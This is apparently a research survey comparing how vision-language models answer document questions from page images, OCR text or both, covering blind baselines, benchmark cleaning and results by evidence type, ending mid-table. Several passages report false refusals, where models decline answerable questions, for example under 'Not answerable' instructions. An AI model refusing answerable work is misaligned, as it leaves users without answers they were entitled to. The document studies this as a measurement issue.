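| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 53.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy without images | 19.9% | 31.4% |
| Replies that declined because of the missing image | 48.0% | 0.8% |
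| Accuracy without images, leaving out those replies | 38% | 32% |

Without the images, Astra's accuracy drops by 34 points and Argon's by 23 or 24. The larger drop doesn't show that Astra depends more on images, because Astra declined to answer nearly half the questions. On the rest, it was right more often than Argon, possibly because it attempted the easier ones. Argon almost always answers even without the images, which is worse for a user whose image fails to upload.

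Two other details affect the 14.5-point average. For ten of the models, the questions differed slightly between the runs with and without images, for example in how the options were formatted. Claude Opus 5.5 returned 500 empty refusals in the run *with* images, which Han and colleagues again scored as wrong. This lowered its score with images to 30.6%, so its drop of under 10 points is a poor measure of how much it uses the images.

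A third kind of blind baseline replaces the image with a blank one, which keeps the input in its usual format. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an all-black picture, and it answered as if the picture supported the question 73.9% of the time. They then trained the model to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On average over four training runs, the rate for blank images fell to 0.4%. However, the model also declined or failed to answer 14.8% of the questions that came with the correct image, up from 2.6%. Blind scores can therefore fall because developers have trained a model to decline, even when the benchmark hasn't changed.

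### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a remedy for benchmarks with guessable questions. Each model under comparison first answers the whole benchmark without the images and without being told that they are missing. B-Clean then deletes every question that at least one of the models got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, then deletes any remaining questions that model can answer. MMLongBench-Doc used GPT-4o for a similar filter.

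Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions after cleaning | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
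| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean deletes about three quarters of each benchmark, and many of those deletions could be due to lucky guesses. If three models picked at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions. Adding more models deletes more questions. Ahmed and colleagues tested the rule with five models on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks. At least one model was right without the image on 2,190 questions (46.1%). The share was 61.0% on multiple-choice questions, where five random guessers would have reached 69.9%, and 86.2% on yes-or-no questions, where they would have reached 96.9%. The models did worse than random guessers partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Only the open-ended questions give a useful count, because random guesses there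 are almost never right. At least one model was right on 17.5% of them.

Cleaning also skews the set of questions, because it removes those whose wording leads a model to the right option and keeps those whose wording leads it to a wrong one. This puts a model that combines the wording with the picture at a disadvantage. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. These low scores therefore don't measure vision alone.

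Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean can miss guessable questions and that its scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They also note that the ranking of models changed on two of the three benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 swapped places by small margins. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

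### Guessing about documents

The answers to document questions are usually much harder to guess. Ahmed and colleagues' test of ten benchmarks includes 500 questions each from DocVQA and InfographicVQA.

| Benchmark | Main format | Blind replies that declined | Questions at least one model got right blind | Same share if five models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | open-ended | 43% | 8% | 1% |
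| InfographicVQA | open-ended | 23% | 33% | 0% |
| MicroVQA | multiple choice | 0% | 74% | 71% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | multiple choice | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| ReXVQA | multiple choice | 13% | 83% | 76% |

Few models could know what a particular letter or form in DocVQA's industry archive contains. Infographics often present public statistics that a model may have seen elsewhere, which could explain the higher figure for InfographicVQA, though Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this. The high share of refusals on DocVQA suggests that a silent baseline could score lower than a forced guess on documents, whereas Asadi and colleagues found the reverse on their benchmarks.

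These figures are rough because GPT-5.5, one of the five models, returned an empty reply to 79% of the blind questions, and a limit on output length cut off long answers. With images, the models averaged only 10% on MMMU-Pro, where Asadi and colleagues' three models scored 68–81%. The DocVQA figures were probably less affected, because its answers are short and the models averaged 89% with the page.

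*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDFs, including financial reports, government documents and product brochures. To find out how many answers models could guess, the MADQA team gave six models only the questions and told them never to refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 9.1% right and GPT-5 got 15.2%, and the six models averaged 11.2%. Judging by the counts, the models were asked about 495 questions, close to the 500 in MADQA's test set. That set deliberately includes 100 questions that almost no model could answer even with the documents, so the rate of correct guesses on all 2,250 may be somewhat higher.

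The MADQA team attributes about 3 of the 11.2 points to chance on questions with two possible answers, and the other 8 to knowledge from training. The chance figure looks too low. It varies by model, although every model faced the same questions, and it closely matches half the number of two-option questions each model got right. But a model guessing at random would get about half of all the two-option questions right, and all of those correct answers would be due to chance. On average, the models' correct answers to two-option questions make up about 6 points, so chance contributes between 3 and 6 points. Knowledge from training accounts for at least some of the rest. For example, GPT-5 correctly answered that John F. Sopko was the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014, and that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934.

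Even so, a blind score of 9–15% is much lower than the 80% or more that the MADQA team cite for models with the evidence. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, using 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including DocVQA, InfographicVQA and ChartQA. They tested six open models on the original questions, with and without the images. Accuracy fell by 34 to 61 points, from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without. These results give mirage scores of 10–15%, compared with the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report.

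Several differences could explain that contrast. Singla and colleagues left the commercial models out of this test to save money, so the largest model has 11 billion parameters, and larger models may remember more and guess better. The models' blind scores are also well below what random guessing would give on four-option questions, which suggests that most of the questions were open-ended or that the models often declined to answer. The results show that these models need the images for these questions, but not how well a stronger model could guess without them.

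A low score without the document shows that a model needs the document, but not whether it needs to see the page. The MADQA team therefore had Gemini 3 Flash look at the gold pages for each question and classify what a reader would need to answer it.

| What the answer calls for | Share of MADQA questions |
|---|---|
| Running text | 42.8% |
| Layout of a form | 28.8% |
| Rows and columns of a table | 21.0% |
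| Visual marks, such as handwriting, checkboxes, stamps and charts | 6.7% |
| Position on the page | 0.7% |

The MADQA team report that 58% of questions benefit from layout, tables or visual marks (57.2% in the detailed count). This figure is one model's judgment about what would help, not a measured loss of accuracy. Most of these questions concern forms and tables, and the team note that converting a PDF to Markdown is a workable alternative to giving the model page images. Charts and diagrams are the main evidence for only 41 questions, or 1.8%.

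## The same questions answered from page images, extracted text, or both

Running the same model on the same questions with different inputs is a more direct test than the MADQA team's classification. Pottanigari and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model answered every question from page images alone, from OCR text alone, and from OCR text followed by the page images. The researchers kept the prompt, judge and scoring the same. In the prompt, they instructed the model to give the shortest possible answer and to reply "Not Answerable" if the context lacked the information.

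The questions came from MMLongBench-Doc and from a private ServiceNow knowledge base of 1,447 product-support articles. The articles have a median length of four pages and contain many screenshots and diagrams. ServiceNow's annotators wrote and reviewed 5,169 questions about them and labeled 93.6% as needing visual evidence, alone or together with text. In one set of runs the models received only the gold pages, and in another they received the whole document and had to find the evidence themselves.

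Providers limit the number of images in a request, so the team never sent more than 50 page images. A 120-page report would lose 70 pages when sent as images but none when sent as text, and the comparison would mix the effect of using images with the effect of missing pages. The main results therefore cover only documents of 50 pages or fewer. This leaves out six of the knowledge-base questions and keeps only 798 of the 1,091 in MMLongBench-Doc.

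### Accuracy on documents of up to 50 pages

| Average accuracy of the four models | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, gold pages | 61.1% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Knowledge base, whole document | 63.0% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, gold pages | 56.4% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, whole document | 57.1% | 65.6% | 64.2% |

Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average with images than with text, and every model did better with images in all four rows. With whole documents, 100 questions cost an average of $1.48 with text, $2.78 with images and $3.51 with both, and answering from images took nearly twice as long as answering from text.

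Given only text, the models answered 61% of the knowledge-base questions, even though the annotators thought nearly all of them needed something visual. OCR also picks up words inside screenshots, such as error messages. Pottanigari and colleagues didn't run a blind baseline, so the models may also have known or guessed some of the answers.

On the knowledge base, all four models scored about two points higher with the whole article's text than with the gold pages' text, possibly because a neighboring page describes in words what the gold page shows in a picture. Images of the whole article gave no such benefit on average.

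The effect of adding text to images depended on the model.

| Change in accuracy when text joins the images (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, gold pages | −0.5 | −0.5 | +5.6 | +4.8 |
| Knowledge base, whole document | +0.3 | 0.0 | +5.5 | +4.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, gold pages | −1.2 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, whole document | +0.5 | −6.7 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

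On the knowledge base's gold pages, the two GPT models gained about five points and the two Gemini models lost half a point, for an average gain of 2.3 points. GPT-5.4 was the best of the four with text from those pages (63.9%) and the worst with images (67.7%), so it may have had trouble reading the screenshots. The error tags are consistent with this. The judge tagged 10.3% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers from images as numerically imprecise, compared with 6.9% with text, 6.8% with both, and 4.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with images. Extracted text may have corrected digits that the GPT models misread, although the tags are one model's judgment.

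Adding text to images hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro most on whole MMLongBench-Doc documents, where its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.3%, slightly below its score with text alone (62.8%). It lost only two points with gold pages, so the loss may grow with the length of the input. Its response times in the worst condition also varied much more than usual between runs, so a technical problem at the provider could have contributed. Pottanigari and colleagues note that we can't tell from the scores how a model combines the two inputs internally.

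### Questions that only one input gets right

On the gold pages of the knowledge base, 19–25% of questions are discordant, while the accuracy gap between text and images is much smaller. These two figures together roughly determine how the discordant questions split between text and images.

| | Discordant questions | Right only with images | Right only with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.7% | 20.0% | 4.7% |
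| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.4% | 16.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 15.8% | 8.8% |

Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 had similar shares of questions that they answered correctly from one input but not the other, but images beat text by 15 points for Flash-Lite and by only 4 for GPT-5.4. The GPT models also had about twice as many questions that they answered correctly from text but not from images, which helps explain why they gained more from having both inputs.

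Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. Pottanigari and colleagues don't report how often that happened, but in another of their comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers from images and from images plus text differed in correctness on 6.7% of the same questions. If noise affects both comparisons equally, it explains at most a third of that model's 20.4% disagreement.

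Pottanigari and colleagues trained a router, a small classifier that reads only the question and chooses text or images as the input. They wanted to find out how much a system could gain by making this choice for each question.

1. Each question becomes a list of word weights (TF-IDF), which are higher for words that are rare in other questions.
2. The training label is "images" if the model was right with images and wrong with text. In every other case it is "text", which is faster. Only 13.2% of the training examples had the label "images".
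3. A logistic regression learns which words predict the "images" label, with extra weight on those rare examples.

They tested the router on documents that it had not seen in training, using whole documents of any length and pooling the four models.

| | Accuracy | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always text | 63.6% | 2.5 |
| Always images | 67.7% | 4.4 |
| Router | 66.2% | 3.1 |

The router sent 26.8% of the questions to images and gained 2.6 points over always using text. Sending the same share at random would gain about 1.1 points (26.8% of the 4.1-point difference between images and text), so choosing by the wording of the questions added about 1.5 points. A perfect router would gain about 13 points if the test questions resemble the training questions. The router is less accurate than always using images but faster, with a median time about 30% shorter. Training it requires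 running every question with both inputs. Pottanigari and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

*Read or Look?* (2026) found that whether extracted text can replace page images depends on the type of evidence a question needs. Using subsets of MMLongBench-Doc, it compares systems that save each page's OCR text, so that a cheaper language model can answer without the images, with systems that keep the images. Images did better on visually rich questions, especially those that depended on a figure or on evidence from several pages. Saved text was often enough for questions about running text on a single page. The paper recommends using saved text only for types of question where testing has shown it to be safe, and keeping the images wherever visual evidence could be lost.

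The same paper also measured false refusals, where a model declines to answer a question whose answer is in the document. It recommends retrying suspicious refusals with the page images. A router that reads only the question can't do this, because the refusal appears in the model's response.

Pottanigari and colleagues' error tags suggest that their models also refused too often when they had only text. With text from the gold pages of MMLongBench-Doc, the judge tagged 52.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers as answers to unanswerable questions, against 42.9% with images. The judge may have used this tag for mistaken refusals as well, though Pottanigari and colleagues take it at face value. On the knowledge base, the judge gave it to 17.7% of Flash-Lite's wrong answers from the text of whole articles and to 6.6% of those from images, even though the published categories (visual, cross-modal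 and textual) account for all 5,169 questions and leave none unanswerable. If the tag does include mistaken refusals, a second attempt with images could recover some of the questions that the models get wrong from text.

### Documents longer than the image limit

An appendix adds the documents longer than 50 pages, which make up a quarter of the documents in MMLongBench-Doc. The models still received at most 50 page images but had the text of every page. Across the full set of 1,091 questions, images still led text, 61% to 56%, but by a smaller margin, and they fell behind on the long documents. Accuracy with images was about 42% for documents of 100–150 pages and 39% for longer ones, while accuracy with text stayed near 58%.

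The published averages for all 1,091 questions and for the 798 about shorter documents are enough to calculate the average scores on the other 293.

| Average accuracy on documents of more than 50 pages | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Whole document, at most 50 page images | 54% | 48% | 58% |

Images led by seven points when the models received the gold pages of these long documents, so the questions don't favor text. The lead disappeared only when the models received the whole document. Combined input did best in that setting, presumably because the models had the full text as well as images of 50 pages.

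Pottanigari and colleagues attribute the reversal to the cap on the number of images, not to images as such. Missing pages are very likely the main cause. But no run gave a model more than 50 images, so the experiment doesn't show whether images would still lead if a model received all 150 pages of a report and had to find one chart among them.

### How much of the gap comes from the text converter

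Visual evidence, OCR errors and differences in how models process the two inputs could all contribute to the better results with images, and Pottanigari and colleagues can't separate these causes. They add that their OCR software isn't state of the art and may read a page less accurately than the models would. In their appendix, they argue less carefully that the gap would stay large even with better OCR, "confirming that visual representations are fundamentally necessary". They base this on a recall comparison of five OCR programs, but they didn't test any model on the questions with better text.

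An earlier paper, *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025), tested how well eight models extracted invoice fields such as dates and totals from page images and from Markdown written by Docling, an open-source parser. On scanned receipts, the best score was 87.46% with images and 47.00% with parsed text. On clean synthetic invoices, all eight models, from the small open Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 84.1% and 85.5% with parsed text, while their scores with images ranged from 45.7% to 96.5%. The parsed-text scores were probably so close because Docling had lost or garbled the same fields for every model. The 40-point gap on receipts may therefore reflect Docling's handling of poor scans more than the value of seeing a page.

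With a stronger converter, the gap can vanish or reverse. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on about 1,000 business documents in many languages from the software company SAP. The task was information extraction, filling in a fixed list of fields such as the order number and the quantity of each item. SAP's own OCR engine supplied the text and kept the layout as whitespace, much as LATIN-Prompt did. The scores are F1, averaged over a supply-chain dataset and a finance dataset.

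| | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.1 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 73.3 | 63.1 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.1 | 50.1 | 71.5 |
| Average of all eleven models | 71 | 68 | 72 |

Only four of the eleven models scored higher with images than with text: Nova Pro and the three Gemini models. Text scores ranged from 66 to 74 and image scores from 50 to 77, so the models differed much more in how well they read page images than in how well they used extracted text. Shen and colleagues conclude that powerful models may not need OCR. The table supports this for the Gemini models, where adding text to images changed the score by about a point or less, but not for models in general. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025.

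A later comparison in the same study unfairly favors images. Shen and colleagues improved the prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro with image input, which raised its score from 76.8 to 78.9, but kept the old prompt for text and combined input.

Their error examples show how each input fails. A model given an image read the part number KL-840I as KL-8401. A model given OCR text reported a quantity of 12, taken from a neighboring row, instead of 3. OCR gets the characters right more often, while the image keeps each number in its row. Delivery notes and invoices print nearly every answer as text, so these results are weak evidence about charts or photographs, which probably account for part of images' lead in document QA.

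*DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better transcription closes the gap. In one set-up, a vision-language model transcribes the page and a language model answers from the transcript. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| | OCR text | Model's transcript | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| InfographicVQA | 75.4% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
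| DUDE (multi-page documents) | 56.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |

On DocVQA, the transcript closed most of the small gap between OCR text and images. On infographics it did worse than ordinary OCR, and Benkirane and colleagues suggest that putting the text into a single sequence loses spatial and visual cues. Each dataset had fewer than 500 questions, so a three-point difference is fewer than 15 questions. On DUDE, images came last by about six points, although Pottanigari and colleagues found images ahead on documents of every length up to 50 pages. The choice of models may explain the conflicting results, since Benkirane and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are smaller or older.

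Small models can do worse with images than with text, even on questions that seem to call for images. In *PILAR*, Shin, Shim and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B the gold pages for 684 questions that a keyword filter had flagged as visual, for mentioning color or clothing, for example. The model matched the reference answer exactly on 26.4% of the questions with text, 18.6% with images and 25.7% with both. Shin and colleagues suggest that a model of this size treats page images as noise.

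The questions also favored text. In an audit, Shin and colleagues found the answer in the OCR text for about 74% of them. For the rest, the gold page was missing from their index.

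## Results split by where the answer lies: text, table, layout, chart or figure

An average over a whole benchmark can hide which questions the images helped with. A model that loses a little on every kind of question when it gets only text can show the same gap as a model that fails nearly every chart question and loses nothing elsewhere. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, therefore split their results by evidence type. The team, from the University of Western Australia and other institutions, gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B the gold pages for the 847 answerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc. The model received those pages in one of four forms:

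- raw text, which PyMuPDF copies from the PDF's text layer
- parser text, the Markdown that a layout-aware parser called PaddleOCR-VL writes from a picture of the page
- parser text together with the page images
- page images alone

The prompt contained only the question and the pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's on 98.3% of the 120 answers checked.

| Accuracy by evidence type (%) | Raw text | Parser text | Parser text and images | Images only |
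|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 39.2 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Table | 40.6 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 37.8 |
| Layout | 28.0 | 37.3 | 50.8 | 44.1 |
| Chart | 18.5 | 19.1 | 45.5 | 43.3 |
| Figure (photographs, diagrams) | 15.5 | 23.8 | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| All questions | 31.9 | 38.8 | 52.5 | 45.6 |

Images help most with charts and figures. Adding them to parser text more than doubles accuracy on charts and nearly doubles it on figures. It does not improve accuracy on tables, where a model given only images scores about 11 points lower than one given only parser text.

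Questions about running text also gain 7.5 points from images, even though the parser is meant to supply the words. This is partly because the evidence types overlap. A question that draws on a paragraph and a chart counts under both types, so some "text" questions need a picture too. The parser also makes mistakes on scans, where images raised accuracy on text questions from 36.9% to 53.8%. On digitally produced PDFs, they raised it only from 50.9% to 55.8%.

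Scans distort the raw-text column even more. About a quarter of the questions concern scanned documents, which usually have no text layer, and the model answered 4.0% of those correctly from raw text. On digital PDFs it scored 40.6% with raw text and 40.2% with parser text, so the parser's seven-point lead in the table comes entirely from scans. Its lead on table questions does too, since on digital PDFs the model answered 47.6% of them correctly from raw text and 45.9% from Markdown that marked the rows and columns. Restoring word positions had raised scores in the early layout experiments, but here the added structure made no measurable difference.

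### Declining and guessing when the chart is missing

One question in the benchmark asks how much time people spent with family and friends in 2010, according to a chart on page 14. The gold page contains only the chart, which PaddleOCR-VL replaced with an image placeholder that had none of the chart's values. Given raw text or parser text, the model replied that the document didn't provide the information, but given the page image, it correctly answered 21%. Xu and colleagues report that the model usually declines to answer when it has only text and the answer is in a chart.

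Accuracy doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong guess, because both score zero on an answerable question. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 chart questions right from text alone. One declines 70 and gets 10 wrong, while the other answers all of them and gets 80 wrong. Both score 20%, but a user can trust most of the first model's answers and few of the second's. In an ablation, lucky guesses also raise the text-only score, and undue caution lowers it.

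With parser text and images, the model answered 45.5% of the chart questions correctly, declined only 7.3% and got about 47% wrong. Most of its remaining errors on charts therefore come from misreading or misusing an image it was given.

Xu and colleagues also varied the instructions. For unanswerable questions they supplied the three pages that a keyword search ranked highest.

| Instruction to the model (parser text and images) | Accuracy, answerable questions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
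|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| Reply "Not answerable" if the evidence lacks the answer | 41.4% | 27.7% | 74.6% |
| The same, and think step by step first | 53.0% | 19.9% | 85.5% |

The instruction to decline lowered accuracy by 11 points and caused the most false refusals on figures (35.5%) and tables (30.3%). Also asking for step-by-step reasoning restored Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, but Gemma-3-12B regained only about one point, which could be chance. Such an instruction therefore causes more false refusals on some evidence types than on others. Results from experiments that include one, as Pottanigari and colleagues' did, reflect these refusals as well as the effect of the input.

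### What a format can't carry and what conversion loses

A model can have the right page but still lack the answer, and Xu and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that the format cannot represent the information, such as the height of an unlabelled bar in plain text. The second is that the conversion damages information the format could represent, as when a parser scrambles a table or a small image blurs the digits. They tested for the first by adding the page image to the text, and for the second by keeping the format the same and varying the conversion quality with several parsers and image sizes.

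They compared PyMuPDF's raw text with the output of three parsers.

| Accuracy on all evidence types (%) | Digital PDFs, text only | Digital PDFs, text and images | Scans, text only | Scans, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 40.6 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 57.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 40.2 | 49.8 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| MinerU 2.5 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 27.4 | 55.7 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 42.3 | 50.2 | 34.3 | 63.7 |

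On digital PDFs, the gap between the best and worst text source shrinks from 15.7 points to 4.2 when the model also has the images. Most of this change comes from MinerU. The other three sources are 2.1 points apart with text alone and 0.5 with images, so the images had little parser error to correct. On scans, images help the model a lot when there is no text layer, but they don't narrow the gap between the three parsers, which is 6.9 points with text alone and 8.0 with images.

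A page image can make up for a parser's mistake. For example, a guidebook lists 13 markets in the Los Angeles area, numbered 14 to 26, with a code beside each. PaddleOCR-VL kept all the names but flattened the list, and the model answered 26, apparently mistaking the last number for the total. The model answered 13 when it had Unlimited-OCR's text, which kept a code next to each name, and also when it had PaddleOCR-VL's text with the page image.

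Text quality made almost no difference on chart questions. On digital PDFs, every text source scored between 17.7% and 25.4% on them, and adding images raised each score by at least 12 points, as one would expect if text cannot capture the missing information. The questions that text alone did answer probably relied on printed labels and captions. *HakushoBench* (2026) found a similar split on questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.6% of the questions from the image, 28.2% from the image's OCR text and 6.1% from the question alone, so the OCR text gave about 60% of the image's gain over the question alone.

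Xu and colleagues limited each page image to one of three sizes. On a US letter page, the limits are roughly 490 by 640 pixels (low), 620 by 810 (medium) and 760 by 990 (high). The main results use the medium size.

| Accuracy (%) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, images only | 25.3 | 37.8 | 42.4 |
| Tables, images and parser text | 48.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Charts, images only | 34.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
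| Charts, images and parser text | 38.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |

Raising image resolution from low to high increases accuracy on tables by 17.1 points when the model has images alone, and by 0.0 points when it also has parser text. One question asks which temperature setting gives ChatGPT the highest alignment score in a table of results. With images alone, the model answered 0.5 at low and medium resolution and 0.1, the correct answer, at high resolution. With parser text, it could read the three scores (85.9, 84.5 and 84.1) as characters, and it answered correctly even at low resolution.

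Charts don't follow this pattern. They gain about 10 points from higher resolution even with parser text, and at the higher resolution, adding the text to the image doesn't improve results. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that text extracted from a page helps with textual evidence but is neutral or harmful for charts and figures.

Even the high setting uses small images; Ma and colleagues rendered their pages with about two and a half times as many pixels. The images-only scores were still rising at the high setting, so the study probably understates what page images alone can do, especially on tables. It gives much stronger evidence that text protects against blur than that images are worse than text for reading tables.

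### The same test on LongDocURL

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 2,325 questions of LongDocURL, again with gold pages. Adding images to parser text raised accuracy by only 3.9 points, from 68.0% to 71.9%, against 13.7 points on MMLongBench-Doc. (Their separate estimate of the same contrast is 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.4.)

| LongDocURL accuracy (%) | Raw text | Parser text | Parser text and images | Images only | Questions |
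|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 74.1 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 74.6 | 1,243 |
| Locating things in the document | 43.5 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 695 |
| Reasoning, such as calculating or counting | 66.8 | 67.5 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 387 |
| All questions | 63.7 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 63.1 | 2,325 |

Several features of LongDocURL favour text. All of its PDFs are digital, and models drafted its questions from parser output. Nearly a third of the questions require the model to locate something, often by naming the section title that matches a description. Images slightly lowered the score on these questions. On questions that require a calculation, images alone scored lowest, at 50.7%, compared with 72.8% for images and text together.

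The share of questions about figures might also explain some of the contrast, but the sources disagree on that share. Xu and colleagues count 871 questions with table evidence and 548 with figure evidence, while the LongDocURL team's own breakdown is nearly the reverse.

### Differences between models

The evidence-type results above come from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Across all question types on MMLongBench-Doc, other models gain very different amounts from images.

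| Accuracy (%) | Parser text | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8 | 45.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.9 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.9 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.3 | 24.1 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.3 | 25.3 | 33.3 |

As the Qwen models grow from 2 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 12 points with parser text and by 25 with images. Llama does worse with images than with text, and adding images to the text doesn't improve its accuracy. Every model was tested on the same questions and pages, so whether a question needs an image also depends on the model.

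Newer commercial models do much better, and their weak point is tables rather than charts. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models images of the gold pages for 1,452 test questions written by people. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% and GPT-6 Astra 80.2%, while both scored about 20% when given only the question. Table questions were the hardest for all nine models. No model scored above 76.0% on them, while the best score on pages that mix text, charts and other elements was 88.9%. Without the document, the models got only 1.6–4.2% of the table questions right, so guessing can't explain their table scores.

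VELD-QA also contains tables that annotators typed out by hand, which stand in for a perfect parser's output. Adding these to the page images raised accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 rose from 27.7% to 68.5% on tables from financial reports but gained only 5.7 points on tables from academic papers. Financial tables are often dense, which may be why they are much harder to read from an image.

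Some of that gain may come from help with finding the evidence, because the typed table is the one the answer depends on. Sourati and colleagues therefore call the result a diagnostic of reading, not a deployable system. They didn't test the typed tables without the images, so their results don't show whether a model with good text still needs the images.

### Text-pure and vision-needed questions

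*MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a different benchmark from MMLongBench-Doc. It covers five kinds of long-input task, one of which uses questions from MMLongBench-Doc. Wang, Yu and colleagues divided these questions into "text-pure" and "vision-needed" according to where the annotators had found the answer. To set input lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, they cut pages that did not contain the answer from long documents and added pages from other documents to short ones.

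One study compared page images with OCR text as input to a vision-language model, then gave the same OCR text to Qwen2.5-32B, the model's text-only counterpart. The second comparison shows whether the vision-language model handles text as well as the text-only one.

| Score of the 32-billion-parameter models | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-pure: VLM with page images | 85.4 | 60.6 | 26.2 |
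| Text-pure: VLM with OCR text | 78.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Text-pure: text-only model with OCR text | 84.0 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Vision-needed: VLM with page images | 41.2 | 41.6 | 34.3 |
| Vision-needed: VLM with OCR text | 28.2 | 28.3 | 19.4 |
| Vision-needed: text-only model with OCR text | 26.3 | 24.9 | 15.2 |

Models do better with page images than with OCR text on vision-needed questions at every document length. On text-pure questions, images are ahead in short documents but far behind in long ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that reading text from images still limits these models when the input is long. Token count may also matter, because OCR text can take fewer tokens than images of the same pages.

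When both had OCR text, the text-only model usually did better than the VLM on text-pure questions, by nearly 15 points at the longest setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model on images reduces its ability to handle long text. For single tables rather than long documents, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues found the reverse.

These numbers are rough. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each dataset, and judging from the overall scores, only about a third were text-pure, so one question changes the score in those rows by about three points. The labels also don't guarantee that a question needs the labeled modality. Shin and colleagues used a keyword filter to identify "vision-needed" questions, but the VLM answered 28% of them from OCR text at 8,000 tokens, and Gemma3-27B scored about the same on them with OCR text (30.4) as with page images (30.3).

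### Extraction errors and reasoning errors

Evidence types show where an answer lies on the page, but not whether a system failed to extract it or failed to use it afterwards. To distinguish these failures, Benkirane and colleagues searched each extracted text for the reference answer in *DISCO*. A model has little chance of answering correctly from text that lacks the answer, but if the text contains it and the final answer is still wrong, the error is in the model's use of the text. The table compares three OCR systems, with GPT-5-mini answering from the text of each.

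| | OCR system | Extracted text contains the answer | Final reply contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Azure Document Intelligence | 87.1% | 84.6% |
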